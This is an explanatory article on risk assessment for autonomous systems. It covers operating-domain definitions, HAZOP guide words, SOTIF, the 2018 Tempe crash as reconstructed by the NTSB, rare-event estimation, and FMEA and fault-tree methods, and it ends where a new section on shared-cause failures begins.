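# Systems-engineering risk assessment for autonomous systems

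## What risk assessment does, and what autonomy changes

Risk assessment is the part of systems engineering in which engineers work out what could go wrong with a machine, how likely and how serious that would be, and what they should change before anyone gets hurt. Systems engineering is the discipline of designing a complex product as a whole and looking after it from first requirements to retirement. Its safety methods were developed mainly for aircraft, weapons, trains and cars with people at the controls. Engineers now also apply them to autonomous systems. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) defines these as systems that make and carry out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, inspection robots and some software agents.

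### The basic terms

One example is a design for a parcel depot where delivery vans move without drivers and people work on foot in the same yard. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) analysed it in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*. A driver leaves the van in a drop-off zone, and the system steers it through washing, charging and loading to a pick-up zone. Cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) cover the whole depot floor, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van also has its own radar and camera, which can trigger its brakes if something is close ahead.

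A *loss* is an outcome that the engineers want to prevent, such as injury, death or destroyed property. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions of its surroundings. A van rolling with failed brakes is a hazard even in an empty yard, but a loss occurs only if someone is in its path. Engineers distinguish the two because they have far more control over the state of the van than over where people walk. Usage varies. Pandey and colleagues list "collision with pedestrian" as the hazardous event in all eight rows of their table, but it is a loss under these definitions. The causes they list (lost braking, unintended acceleration, a late path update) are closer to hazards.

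Safety engineers define *risk* as the likelihood of a loss combined with its severity. *Risk Management*, an article by Conrow, Madachy and colleagues in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), explains that one family of standards defines risk in this way, while another treats it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. The two definitions are easy to confuse, but a project can be late and over budget without being unsafe, or unsafe while on time and within budget.

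*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. It is almost never zero, so *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) follows an older US military standard in defining safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, distinguish it from risk assessment. A risk assessment produces an estimate based on assumptions about how the system behaves, and assurance demonstrates that the real system behaves that way. Separate organisations may carry out the assessment and the assurance.

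### The assessment cycle

An assessment starts by defining the system's parts, its functions and the conditions in which it should work (for vehicles, the operational design domain). Mistakes in this definition carry through the rest of the assessment. In the depot analysis, Pandey and colleagues describe a yard with speeds of at most 15 mph, but their risk ratings cover a high-speed mode of up to 25 mph. An engineer sizing the brakes would need to know which limit applies.

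The next step is to find hazards. Pandey and colleagues applied four guide words to each required function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For the radio link between building and van, "loss" means the van receives no new path, and "intermittent" means it follows an old one. The analysts then connect causes to effects, working either upwards from a known fault to its effects or downwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Pandey and colleagues left the detailed component-by-component upward analysis to future work.

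Then they rate each risk to decide where to put their effort. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the ratings run from QM (no special safety requirement) through A to D, the strictest. The depot's emergency stop rated QM with slow vans and restricted access for people, and C with fast vans and unrestricted foot traffic, even though the stop mechanism was the same.

The next step is to reduce the risk, for which Conrow and colleagues give four options: avoid the risk, control it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Fencing workers out of the driving area avoids the risk, automatic braking controls it, and insurance transfers the financial part. Teams often choose control without weighing the other options, which Conrow and colleagues consider a standard pitfall.

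After that the engineers gather evidence that the safeguards work, through verification (checking that the system meets its written requirements) and validation (checking that it does what people need). The depot analysis shows why both matter. One requirement tells the van to stop if the radio link is silent for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues justify the figure by saying that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its on-board sensors. In fact it covers 10 metres in a second and a half, and about 20 metres in three seconds. A van built to the requirement would pass verification but still travel twice its sensor range before reacting to the lost link, so somebody also has to check the reasoning behind the figure.

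Finally, the operator monitors the system in use and feeds the findings back into the start of the process, because some risks always escape detection, however thorough the search, according to Conrow and colleagues. They also warn of the "sea of green", where every progress indicator for a safety plan looks healthy but the risk has hardly fallen.

### Where the steps sit on the V-model

Systems engineers often draw a project as a letter V, a picture that goes back to Forsberg and Mooz in 1991. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2025) puts user needs at the upper left and a system that users have validated at the upper right. *Module 2*, a tutorial on the systems-engineering life cycle, describes the levels between. Going down the left arm, engineers split requirements for the whole system into requirements for subsystems and then components. They build the components at the bottom. Going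 up the right arm, they test components, then subsystems, then the whole system, each against the requirements at the same height on the left. For the depot, a requirement that the radar detect a person at 10 metres would pair with a bench test of the radar, and a requirement that workers can cross the yard safely would pair with a trial of the complete depot.

The assessment steps map roughly onto the V as follows. The right-hand column gives the nearest match among the eight elements of MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, as the Defense Department lists them in *System Safety*.

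| Step | Place on the V | Nearest element in MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system | Top of the left arm | Document the safety approach |
| Find hazards | Top of the left arm, again at each level below | Identify and document hazards |
| Trace causes | Down the left arm, as the design gains detail | No separate element |
| Rate risk | Left arm, with revisions as causes emerge | Assess and document risk |
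| Reduce risk | Left arm and bottom | Identify mitigation measures; reduce risk |
| Gather evidence | Right arm | Verify and validate risk reduction; accept risk |
| Monitor | Beyond the top of the right arm | Manage life-cycle risk |

The V in SEBoK's *Vee Life Cycle Model* covers only the concept and development stages, so monitoring has no proper place on the diagram. A vertical two-headed arrow shows that risk analysis and validation continue throughout the design work. However, STAT COE, a test-science centre at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, complains that projects treat the two arms of the V as separate jobs, so they find most risks too late to mitigate them.

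### Inside an autonomous system

An analyst needs to know how an autonomous system works to identify what could go wrong with it. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system using a four-part loop. The system *senses* its surroundings, for instance by measuring air pressure with a barometer. It *understands* them by deriving more abstract properties, such as altitude, from the raw readings. The sensed and derived properties together make up its world model. The system *decides* on a course of action based on that model, then *acts*, which changes the surroundings and starts the loop again.

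In the depot, most of this loop lies outside the van. Sensors in the building collect data, the central computer works out where everyone is and will be and plans the paths, and the van acts on them. A second, shorter loop runs on board, from radar and camera to the emergency brake. Dividing the loop into steps lets the analyst look for two separate kinds of failure. The world model may be wrong, as when the computer misses a crouching worker, or it may be right but the decision bad, as when the computer detects the worker and still plans a path that passes too close.

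Engineers can write any of these parts as explicit rules or train them on data. A part whose behaviour comes from training is called a *learned component*. To build a learned pedestrian detector, engineers show a program many labelled images and adjust it until its answers match the labels. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, a programme description from the US Defense Department's research agency, adds that a learned component may keep learning during operation. Many do not, because their developers freeze them before release.

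### What autonomy changes

Established risk assessment methods have coped well with some older driverless systems. The Docklands Light Railway in London runs its trains without drivers, and McDermid and colleagues note that systems of its kind have good safety records. Physical barriers limit access to the tracks, and a signalling system controls the trains' movement. The railway's engineers could list nearly everything a train would meet because they had installed most of it. Newer systems differ from the railway in their surroundings, in how fully their objectives can be stated, and often in how they acquire their behaviour. They also lack the person who used to compensate for gaps in all three areas.

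A human operator does a lot of unrecorded safety work. A driver notices that the brakes feel soft, or that a child has run behind a parked lorry, and compensates. Without a driver, the system must be designed to make these corrections itself. A human backup helps less than one might hope. Thieme and colleagues recount the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car under automated control detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The software neither predicted her path correctly nor slowed the car. The design relied on the operator to take over, but the operator was looking at her phone. For this reason, McDermid and colleagues suspect that cars that share control with a driver may be riskier than cars that never hand control back.

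In open environments, the list of things to analyse is very long and keeps changing. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a US workshop series, notes that these environments evolve, can change abruptly and may include adversaries. The depot is more open than the railway but less open than the street. It has a perimeter and the system has a record of every van, but people may walk about in it, and the site's managers can decide how freely.

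People state their objectives only in part. Someone asked to drive from York to London fills in the rest without being told. McDermid and colleagues regard handing those unstated decisions to a machine, which lacks a human grasp of context, as the most fundamental challenge. Thieme and colleagues describe an incident that illustrates the problem. In September 2022 a robotaxi in San Francisco stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee moved it. The car was within its permitted operating conditions, and stopping is usually the cautious choice, but the design had apparently not settled where to stop.

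When behaviour is learned, analysts no longer have a written rule that they can read and try to break. No line of code in a trained detector defines what a pedestrian is. Topcu and colleagues expect that engineers may be able to prove properties of a vehicle's control module mathematically, but that evidence about perception by neural networks will have to be statistical. Systems that keep learning in service pose a further problem because, according to DARPA, existing approaches to assurance assume that learning stops by then.

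### Two meanings of "assured autonomy"

The phrase "assured autonomy" goes back at least to August 2017, when DARPA was launching its programme of that name, according to Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017). DARPA used the phrase fairly narrowly. The programme aimed to produce software tools for the "continual assurance" of physical machines with learned components. Engineers would provisionally establish at design time that a machine was safe and worked correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that judgement as the machine and its environment changed.

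In their 2020 workshop report, Topcu and colleagues define assured autonomy more broadly, as "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society", and they include security, privacy, ethics and effects on employment. Abeywickrama and colleagues quote that definition but focus mainly on safety, the sense that matters for the methods here.

### Supplement or rethink

How much of the established practice still applies to autonomous systems is disputed. McDermid and colleagues hold that autonomy does not undermine it. In their view, engineers should still look for single points of failure and work through component faults one by one, with a detector's misclassifications added to the list. McDermid and colleagues add a process for assessing the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, a matching one for its learned components, and an explicit step for keeping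 the system safe when it operates outside its intended conditions.

Topcu and colleagues call for "a major re-think" and warn against merely repurposing what exists. They argue that verification at design time depends on assumptions drawn from what engineers know about the system and its environment. If the system learns and the environment changes, that knowledge and the verification based on it go out of date. They would therefore replace "design, verify, and deploy" with provisional verification, constant rechecking of the assumptions and repeated redesign.

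The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Topcu and colleagues still recommend established mathematical techniques such as model checking, and McDermid and colleagues include monitoring and updating in their framework. Thieme and colleagues take a position in between. They write that the foundations of risk assessment will not differ much and that current methods are a good starting point, but they wonder whether analysts can keep working scenario by scenario when a small change in a scenario can make a learned component fail.

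Which view is right seems to depend largely on how long an assessment's assumptions stay true. In a fenced depot with frozen software, they may hold for years, and the view that existing methods need only be supplemented looks right. On a public street, with software that the developer retrains every few months, familiar methods can still be used to search for hazards, but evidence gathered before release quickly loses its value, so Topcu and colleagues have the stronger argument there. The methods McDermid and colleagues propose are in use, including in an independent team's work on emergency braking for pedestrians, whereas Topcu and colleagues concede that the principles they want do not exist yet. McDermid and colleagues admit that their own approach is not precise about how much evidence is enough.

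## Describing the operating conditions and finding hazardous scenarios

Engineers begin assessing a vehicle by writing down its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions they designed it to work in. They then search those conditions for *hazardous scenarios*, sequences of events and conditions in which the system reaches a hazard.

### Writing an operational design domain

ISO 34503 is the international standard for the ODDs of automated road vehicles. It groups the conditions under three headings (ISO, 2023). *Scenery* covers things that stay in place, such as the type of road, its lanes, surface, signs and junctions. *Environmental conditions* covers weather, particles in the air, light and radio connectivity. *Dynamic elements* covers the automated vehicle and its speed, along with the other people and vehicles on the road.

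Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) limited the conditions in which its test cars could drive themselves in Tempe, Arizona. The limits appear in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fatal crash there in 2018. The cars could drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, but not on highways. ATG ruled out heavy rain and snow but allowed wet roads. It set no limit on light, so the cars also drove at night. The software enforced only one of the limits. It would not engage unless the car was on a route that ATG had already mapped. The human operator had to judge whether the rain was too heavy.

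None of these limits concerns what other people might do, and the effect of that omission depends on how one reads the ODD. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two conventions from OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs. In restrictive mode, anything the author does not list is outside the ODD, while in permissive mode, anything the author does not exclude is inside it. ATG's cars should not have been driving on a street where people cross between junctions if the ODD was restrictive, but had to be able to handle those people if it was permissive.

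Some engineers write the ODD as code so that a computer can check it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) does this in restrictive mode for a road in Sweden. Its template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and it has no default for the direction of travel, so whoever writes the ODD must choose left or right. Checks like these catch contradictions and blanks in the listed entries, but they miss any entry that nobody thought to create.

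The same exercise works away from roads. For a delivery drone, permitted airspace, altitude and landing sites would replace lanes and junctions, and wind would matter far more. McDermid and colleagues use the broader term "operational domain model" for this reason. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) treats the communications link as one part of the ODD for remote driving. It also describes Rødseth and colleagues' "operational envelope" for ships, which includes the capabilities of the human operators and the fallbacks. A similar envelope for ATG's cars would have had to cover the operator's attention.

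### How the description bounds the analysis

An operational design domain (ODD) makes the search for hazards finite. Skoglund and colleagues describe this as cutting off the long tail of increasingly improbable situations at a point where the risk from the omitted ones is low enough. This reduces the amount of testing, but someone has to justify the cutoff because the omitted situations can still occur on the street.

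ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the system, from the *target operational domain*, which describes the real conditions in the place of deployment. It accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur there, so the vehicle also needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests judging both whether the ODD is valid and complete and whether the hazard analysis is complete within it. A team can analyze the hazards within an ODD well even if the ODD itself is invalid or incomplete.

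A scenario adds behaviour to the conditions that an ODD describes. If the ODD includes urban roads at night with pedestrians present, one scenario is a person stepping out from behind a parked van when the car is 30 metres away. ISO's procedure starts from the ODD and combines it with behaviours from a library, including undesirable ones. ISO also calls for tests outside the ODD, to check that nobody can misuse the system there.

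### Finding hazards with guide words

The guide words used in the depot analysis come from an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1970s to examine chemical plants, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). A team from different disciplines takes one element of the design at a time, picks one of its attributes and combines it with a guide word, a short word or phrase that suggests a departure from what the designers intended. For a valve, combining the attribute "flow" with the guide words "too much" gives excessive flow. The team then discusses what could cause this and what would result.

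Each guide word has a set meaning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) defines "no" as the complete negation of the intention and "early" as something happening before its intended time. The standard list suits pipes and valves better than driving, so analysts have to adapt it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that no systematic method exists for this, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study. The results are also questionable when the study's boundary is vague or very large, which is another reason to write the ODD first.

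Take the function "yield to a pedestrian". The intention is that when someone is in the car's path or about to enter it, the car slows in time to stop short of them and waits until they are clear. An analysis of that function might begin like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | How it might arise | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The car does not yield | The software takes the person for a fixed object | The car hits the person at full speed |
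| More | The car brakes too hard, or for nobody | A drifting plastic bag looks like a person | The driver behind runs into the car |
| Less | The car slows, but too little to stop short | A wet road lengthens the stopping distance | The car hits the person at reduced speed |
| Early | The car stops long before anyone crosses | The software expects someone at a bus stop to cross | Impatient drivers overtake as the person steps out |
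| Late | The car brakes after the last point at which it could stop | A parked van hides the person | The car hits the person |
| Intermittent | The car yields, moves off, then yields again | The detector loses sight of the person for moments at a time | The person steps out, trusting that the car has stopped |

The rows interact, so an engineer who makes the car wait for stronger evidence before it brakes will reduce the "more" deviations but increase the "late" ones. The engineer also needs to repeat the table for different situations, because "less" means something different on a dry 20 mph street than on a wet 45 mph road.

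Deciding how many situations are enough is a matter of judgement. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) examines a project in which experts went straight from the ODD and a list of malfunctions to hazardous scenarios. Their results started from 14 distinct operational situations, which differed in features such as the vehicle's speed and position, the layout of the hard shoulder and the traffic. McDermid and colleagues think the only realistic way to identify hazards in complex surroundings is scenario by scenario, and they raise the concern of whether the scenarios are sufficient. They also use a modified HAZOP for errors in perception.

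### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's cars was driving itself north through Tempe at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her early enough for it to stop. The failures that followed depended largely on how ATG had designed the software to predict movement.

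The software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent movement and from a goal typical of its class. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's movement that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, because it discarded an object's movement history whenever the object's class changed.

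The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
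| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

She walked steadily towards the car's lane, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the car did not brake hard. ATG worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had designed the software to wait one second before emergency braking while the system checked the danger or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. When it ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The car sounded an alarm, planned a gentle slowdown and hit her at 39 mph. In the terms of the HAZOP table, the delay ATG added to prevent "more" braking than necessary made the braking "late".

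ATG knew that people crossed the road between junctions. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB report and "occasionally" according to another. ATG's operator training covered jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians, but its software design made no provision for people crossing between junctions.

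The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed ATG's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" first among the company's contributing failures, along with poor oversight of operators and weak measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The Board did not expect a developmental system to classify every pedestrian correctly, but it said ATG should have anticipated this limitation and added other layers of protection. It also named the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

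The car already had one such layer, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but ATG had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and ATG's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

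After the crash, ATG changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere and would keep an object's history when its class changed. In ATG's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. This is evidence that ATG had fixed this scenario, but little evidence that the software could handle others that the design leaves out.

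### Hazards without a fault

ATG's system reported no sensor or system failure on the crash trip, so an analysis limited to broken parts would have found little. *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the subject of the standard ISO 21448, concerns such hazards, which arise without a failure. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists their sources as functional insufficiencies, performance limits, foreseeable misuse by drivers and unexpected conditions. It gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in particular lighting.

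The lighting in that example is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns a weakness in the design into hazardous behaviour. The weakness may cause no harm for years until the condition occurs. Whether a scenario is hazardous therefore depends on the car as well as the street. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) discusses a pedestrian about to step out between parked vehicles, a scenario it counts as hazardous in the SOTIF sense only if the automated vehicle behaves hazardously in it.

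ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person uses a crossing in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered a person in a carnival costume, but the car would stop | Area 3: nobody has noticed that the car ignores skateboarders |

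The skateboarder is ISO's own example, as *PCICF* (2025) recounts it. The detector ignores the person because they move faster than the pedestrians in its training data. (The scenario presumably stopped being unknown when ISO printed it.)

Testing should shrink both hazardous areas, area 2 (known scenarios) and area 3 (unknown scenarios). For a known hazardous scenario, engineers improve the design or narrow the ODD, then test again until the scenario belongs in area 1. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, varied simulations and road driving, and each one they find moves from area 3 to area 2. Engineers cannot measure area 3 directly, so they have to infer from the search how much of it is left.

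The Tempe crash is closer to area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) than to area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios), because ATG's operators and trainers knew that people cross the road between junctions. "Known" in the diagram has to mean known to the people who design and approve the system, because otherwise a company can have the information and not act on it.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) organises the search around a list of potential triggering conditions, each given measurable values and built into simulated test cases. The function's performance was compared with and without each condition. If performance changed, testers could treat the condition as a real trigger and find the level at which it started to matter, such as the rainfall at which a camera begins to miss people. The paper acknowledges that real triggering conditions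 are infinite in number and that nobody can cover them all by hand. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) adds that conditions depend on one another, which makes their likelihood hard to calculate. Rain, for instance, often brings poor light and slippery roads.

### How quickly scenarios multiply

The depot analysts limited their assessment to two speed ranges, two levels of access and eight hazards. This produced 32 ratings, few enough for a team to discuss every one.

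A public road has many operating conditions. Suppose a team lists ten, such as rain, light and road type, and gives each five values. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If each takes one minute to simulate, a single computer needs about 18.6 years, and a thousand computers need just under a week. If the team also varies a pedestrian's starting position, walking speed and moment of stepping out, again with five values each, the total rises to about 1.2 billion, and the thousand computers need more than two years.

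Teams usually can't test every combination of operating conditions, so they have to select some. They can rule out impossible combinations, such as heavy snow at 30°C, but this rarely shortens the list enough. One method that needs few tests is to start from ordinary conditions and change one at a time. With ten conditions and four alternative values for each, this takes 40 tests plus the baseline. It finds problems caused by a single changed condition but misses those that occur only when several change together.

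*Pairwise* selection goes further by ensuring that every pair of values from different conditions appears in at least one test. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen tests cover them all. Pairwise selection can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as darkness, a pushed bicycle and a crossing far from any junction. Covering all triples takes at least 125 tests. A team can use its remaining effort to test combinations that are common where the system is deployed or that would have the worst consequences.

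ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse how much of it they have covered. The resulting percentage only accounts for conditions the team has listed. Suppose a team runs all 9,765,625 combinations of its listed conditions and reports 100 percent coverage, but every simulated pedestrian used a marked crossing because nobody had listed where pedestrians cross as a condition. If someone then adds it with two values, "at a crossing" and "elsewhere", the total doubles to 19.5 million and coverage falls to 50 percent, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

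Driving the same route repeatedly does not solve this problem. If each of the fleet's 50,000 trips covered the full 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, ATG's cars had driven about 560,000 miles there before the crash.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A log of past encounters does hold some evidence about future surprises. The best-known way to extract it is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Ecologists face a similar problem when they ask how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The estimate is

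*chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n*

where *n* is the number of observations so far and *f₁* is the number of types observed exactly once. To see why it works, pick any entry in the log and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been a surprise only if its type appeared nowhere else in the log. The share of such entries is therefore a fair guide to the chance that the next one will be new.

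Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 unusual encounters over 500,000 miles, and 120 types occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next unusual encounter will be a new type is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2 percent. The fleet has an unusual encounter every 50 miles on average, so it should expect a new type about every 4,200 miles. A team can track whether the rate of new types per mile falls as testing continues.

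Fixing the dangerous surprises a fleet meets reduces the danger faster when there are a few common types than when there are many rare ones. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles in each of two cities. The first city has ten types of surprise, each occurring once per 10 million miles. The second has 10,000 types, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. A fleet drives 20 million miles in each city and fixes every type it meets. In the first city, it will probably meet about 86 percent of the types and reduce the danger by the same proportion. In the second, it will meet about 20 of the 10,000 types and reduce the danger by 0.2 percent.

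*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) objects to SOTIF's repeated cycle of finding and fixing triggering events. If these events have a heavy tail, as in the second city, finding enough of them may be too expensive for any developer, even when the car handles every known hazard well. Good–Turing can at least help a team tell which city it is in. Both logs would hold about 20 encounters. In the first, about 2.7 types would appear exactly once, giving an estimate of 13.5 percent. In the second, nearly every entry would be unique, so the estimate would be close to 100 percent. This works only if the fleet keeps logging types that the team has already fixed.

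The formula assumes that observations are independent draws from a mix that does not change. Test fleets often break that assumption. Repeated trips around one loop produce similar encounters, which are poor evidence about another city or season. The result also depends on how finely the team sorts encounters into types. "Pedestrian" may have thousands of entries, while "pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road" has one. Someone also has to recognise a new type when it appears. A log that relied on the labels from ATG's software would have recorded the woman in Tempe as a vehicle, a bicycle and an "other".

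Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from types that nobody has seen to types with too few examples. Their "blind-spot mass", *B*, is the probability that a system in use meets a state with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. Overall accuracy is then (1 − *B*) times the accuracy on well-supported states plus *B* times the accuracy on the rest. If *B* is 10 percent, a system that is right 99 percent of the time on well-supported states and 60 percent of the time on the rest has an overall accuracy of about 95 percent, which could look reassuring.

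Pal and colleagues tested the measure on wearable motion sensors and hospital records. One motion dataset held 1,533 five-second recordings from two people. The recordings fell into 14 states when sorted by activity alone, and 78 when the researchers added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was also about 95 percent for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take this agreement as a sign that the method applies to machine learning generally.

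That conclusion seems too strong. With 275 admissions spread over many codes, few codes could reach five examples, and in the motion data the result rose as the researchers divided the states more finely. The match may therefore reflect how finely they divided both datasets. The motion recordings also overlap by half, so they are not independent. Pal and colleagues calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give unseen states a value of zero. The 95 percent is therefore the share of the data in rare states that did occur. A Good–Turing estimate at the same threshold would be at least as high, because it would also count states with exactly five examples.

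Comparable public figures for road fleets and measured rates of new surprises per mile are hard to find. Even a good estimate would give only the chance of meeting something new, which might be a harmless carnival costume or a person the car does not recognise. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences. This can work for rare states that someone has observed, but the weight for an unseen state would be a guess.

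## Tracing hazards to component failures and perception errors

Once engineers have described a hazardous scenario, they can use two long-established methods to work out which parts of the system could cause it. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts and follows their failures up to the hazard. A *fault tree* works down from the hazard to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both methods suit parts that wear out or break, but they fit a trained pedestrian detector less well.

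### Working up from the parts

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to a car system that warns of a collision and then brakes if the driver does not respond. They split the system into components, noted each one's purpose, and listed the ways it could fail (its *failure modes*), with the cause and effect of each. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For example, a leak in a brake line lowers the pressure, and low pressure is then a failure mode of the brakes.

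An illustrative FMEA of the emergency braking on board one of the depot vans might begin like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Returns no objects | Mud on the cover | Only the camera can trigger the brakes | Self-test of signal strength | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Camera | Repeats an old image | Software fault | Only the radar can trigger the brakes | Check that the frame number changes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
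| Pedestrian detector | Misses a crouching worker | Few crouching people in the training images | Only the radar can trigger the brakes | None while driving | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Brakes | Low pressure | Leaking line | The van cannot stop in time | Pressure sensor | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The last column is the *risk priority number* (RPN), the product of three ranks from 1 to 5 for how severe the effect is (S), how often the cause occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D). Teams usually address the problems with the highest RPNs first. In the detection scale that Sulaman and colleagues print, however, a 5 means that existing checks will very probably detect the cause. Using that scale unchanged gives higher priority to problems that are easier to catch, so anyone who reuses a scale should check its direction.

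Multiplying ranks can mislead even when the scales are right, because ranks show only order. On the occurrence scale of Sulaman and colleagues, rank 1 means a probability of 0.01 percent and rank 5 means 50 percent. Moving from rank 1 to rank 5 therefore raises the probability 5,000-fold but the RPN only fivefold.

The numbers chosen for the ranks can also decide which failure comes first. In the table, the muddy radar (12) comes ahead of the leaking brakes (10). If the team labelled the same five ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the brakes would come first, with 32 to the radar's 16, even though the team's judgment of each failure was the same. Ties are also common, because the 125 possible combinations of ranks give only 30 different products. A rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can get the same number, so it is safer to review every high-severity row regardless of its RPN.

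FMEA is also limited because analysts consider one cause at a time. They assume the camera works when they fill in the radar row, and vice versa, so no row covers the case in which both sensors miss the same person.

### Working down from the hazard

A fault tree represents such combinations. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, such as "the van does not brake in time for a person in its path", and connects it to its causes through gates. The event above an *OR gate* occurs if any one of the causes below it occurs, while the event above an *AND gate* requires all of them to occur together. In the van, either sensor can trigger the brakes, so the top event occurs if the brakes fail OR if the camera AND the radar both miss the person.

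A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that is just sufficient for the top event: take any one away and the rest are not enough. This tree has two:

- the brakes fail
- the camera misses the person and the radar misses the person

The first contains only one event, which makes the brakes a single point of failure.

If two causes have probabilities *p₁* and *p₂* and are independent, the gates combine them as follows:

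*AND: P = p₁ × p₂*

*OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*, which is close to *p₁ + p₂* when both are small

Two events are independent if knowing that one has occurred does not change the probability of the other. Assuming independence matters much more at AND gates than at OR gates, because multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate can understate the risk many times over if the causes are dependent, while adding them at an OR gate never understates it, however the causes are related.

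To take an illustrative example, suppose the camera and the radar each miss a pedestrian in 1 of 100 encounters, and the brakes fail in 1 of 100,000. If all three events are independent, the hazard has a probability of about

*(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.00001 = 0.00011*

or 1.1 in 10,000 encounters.

### When failures share a cause

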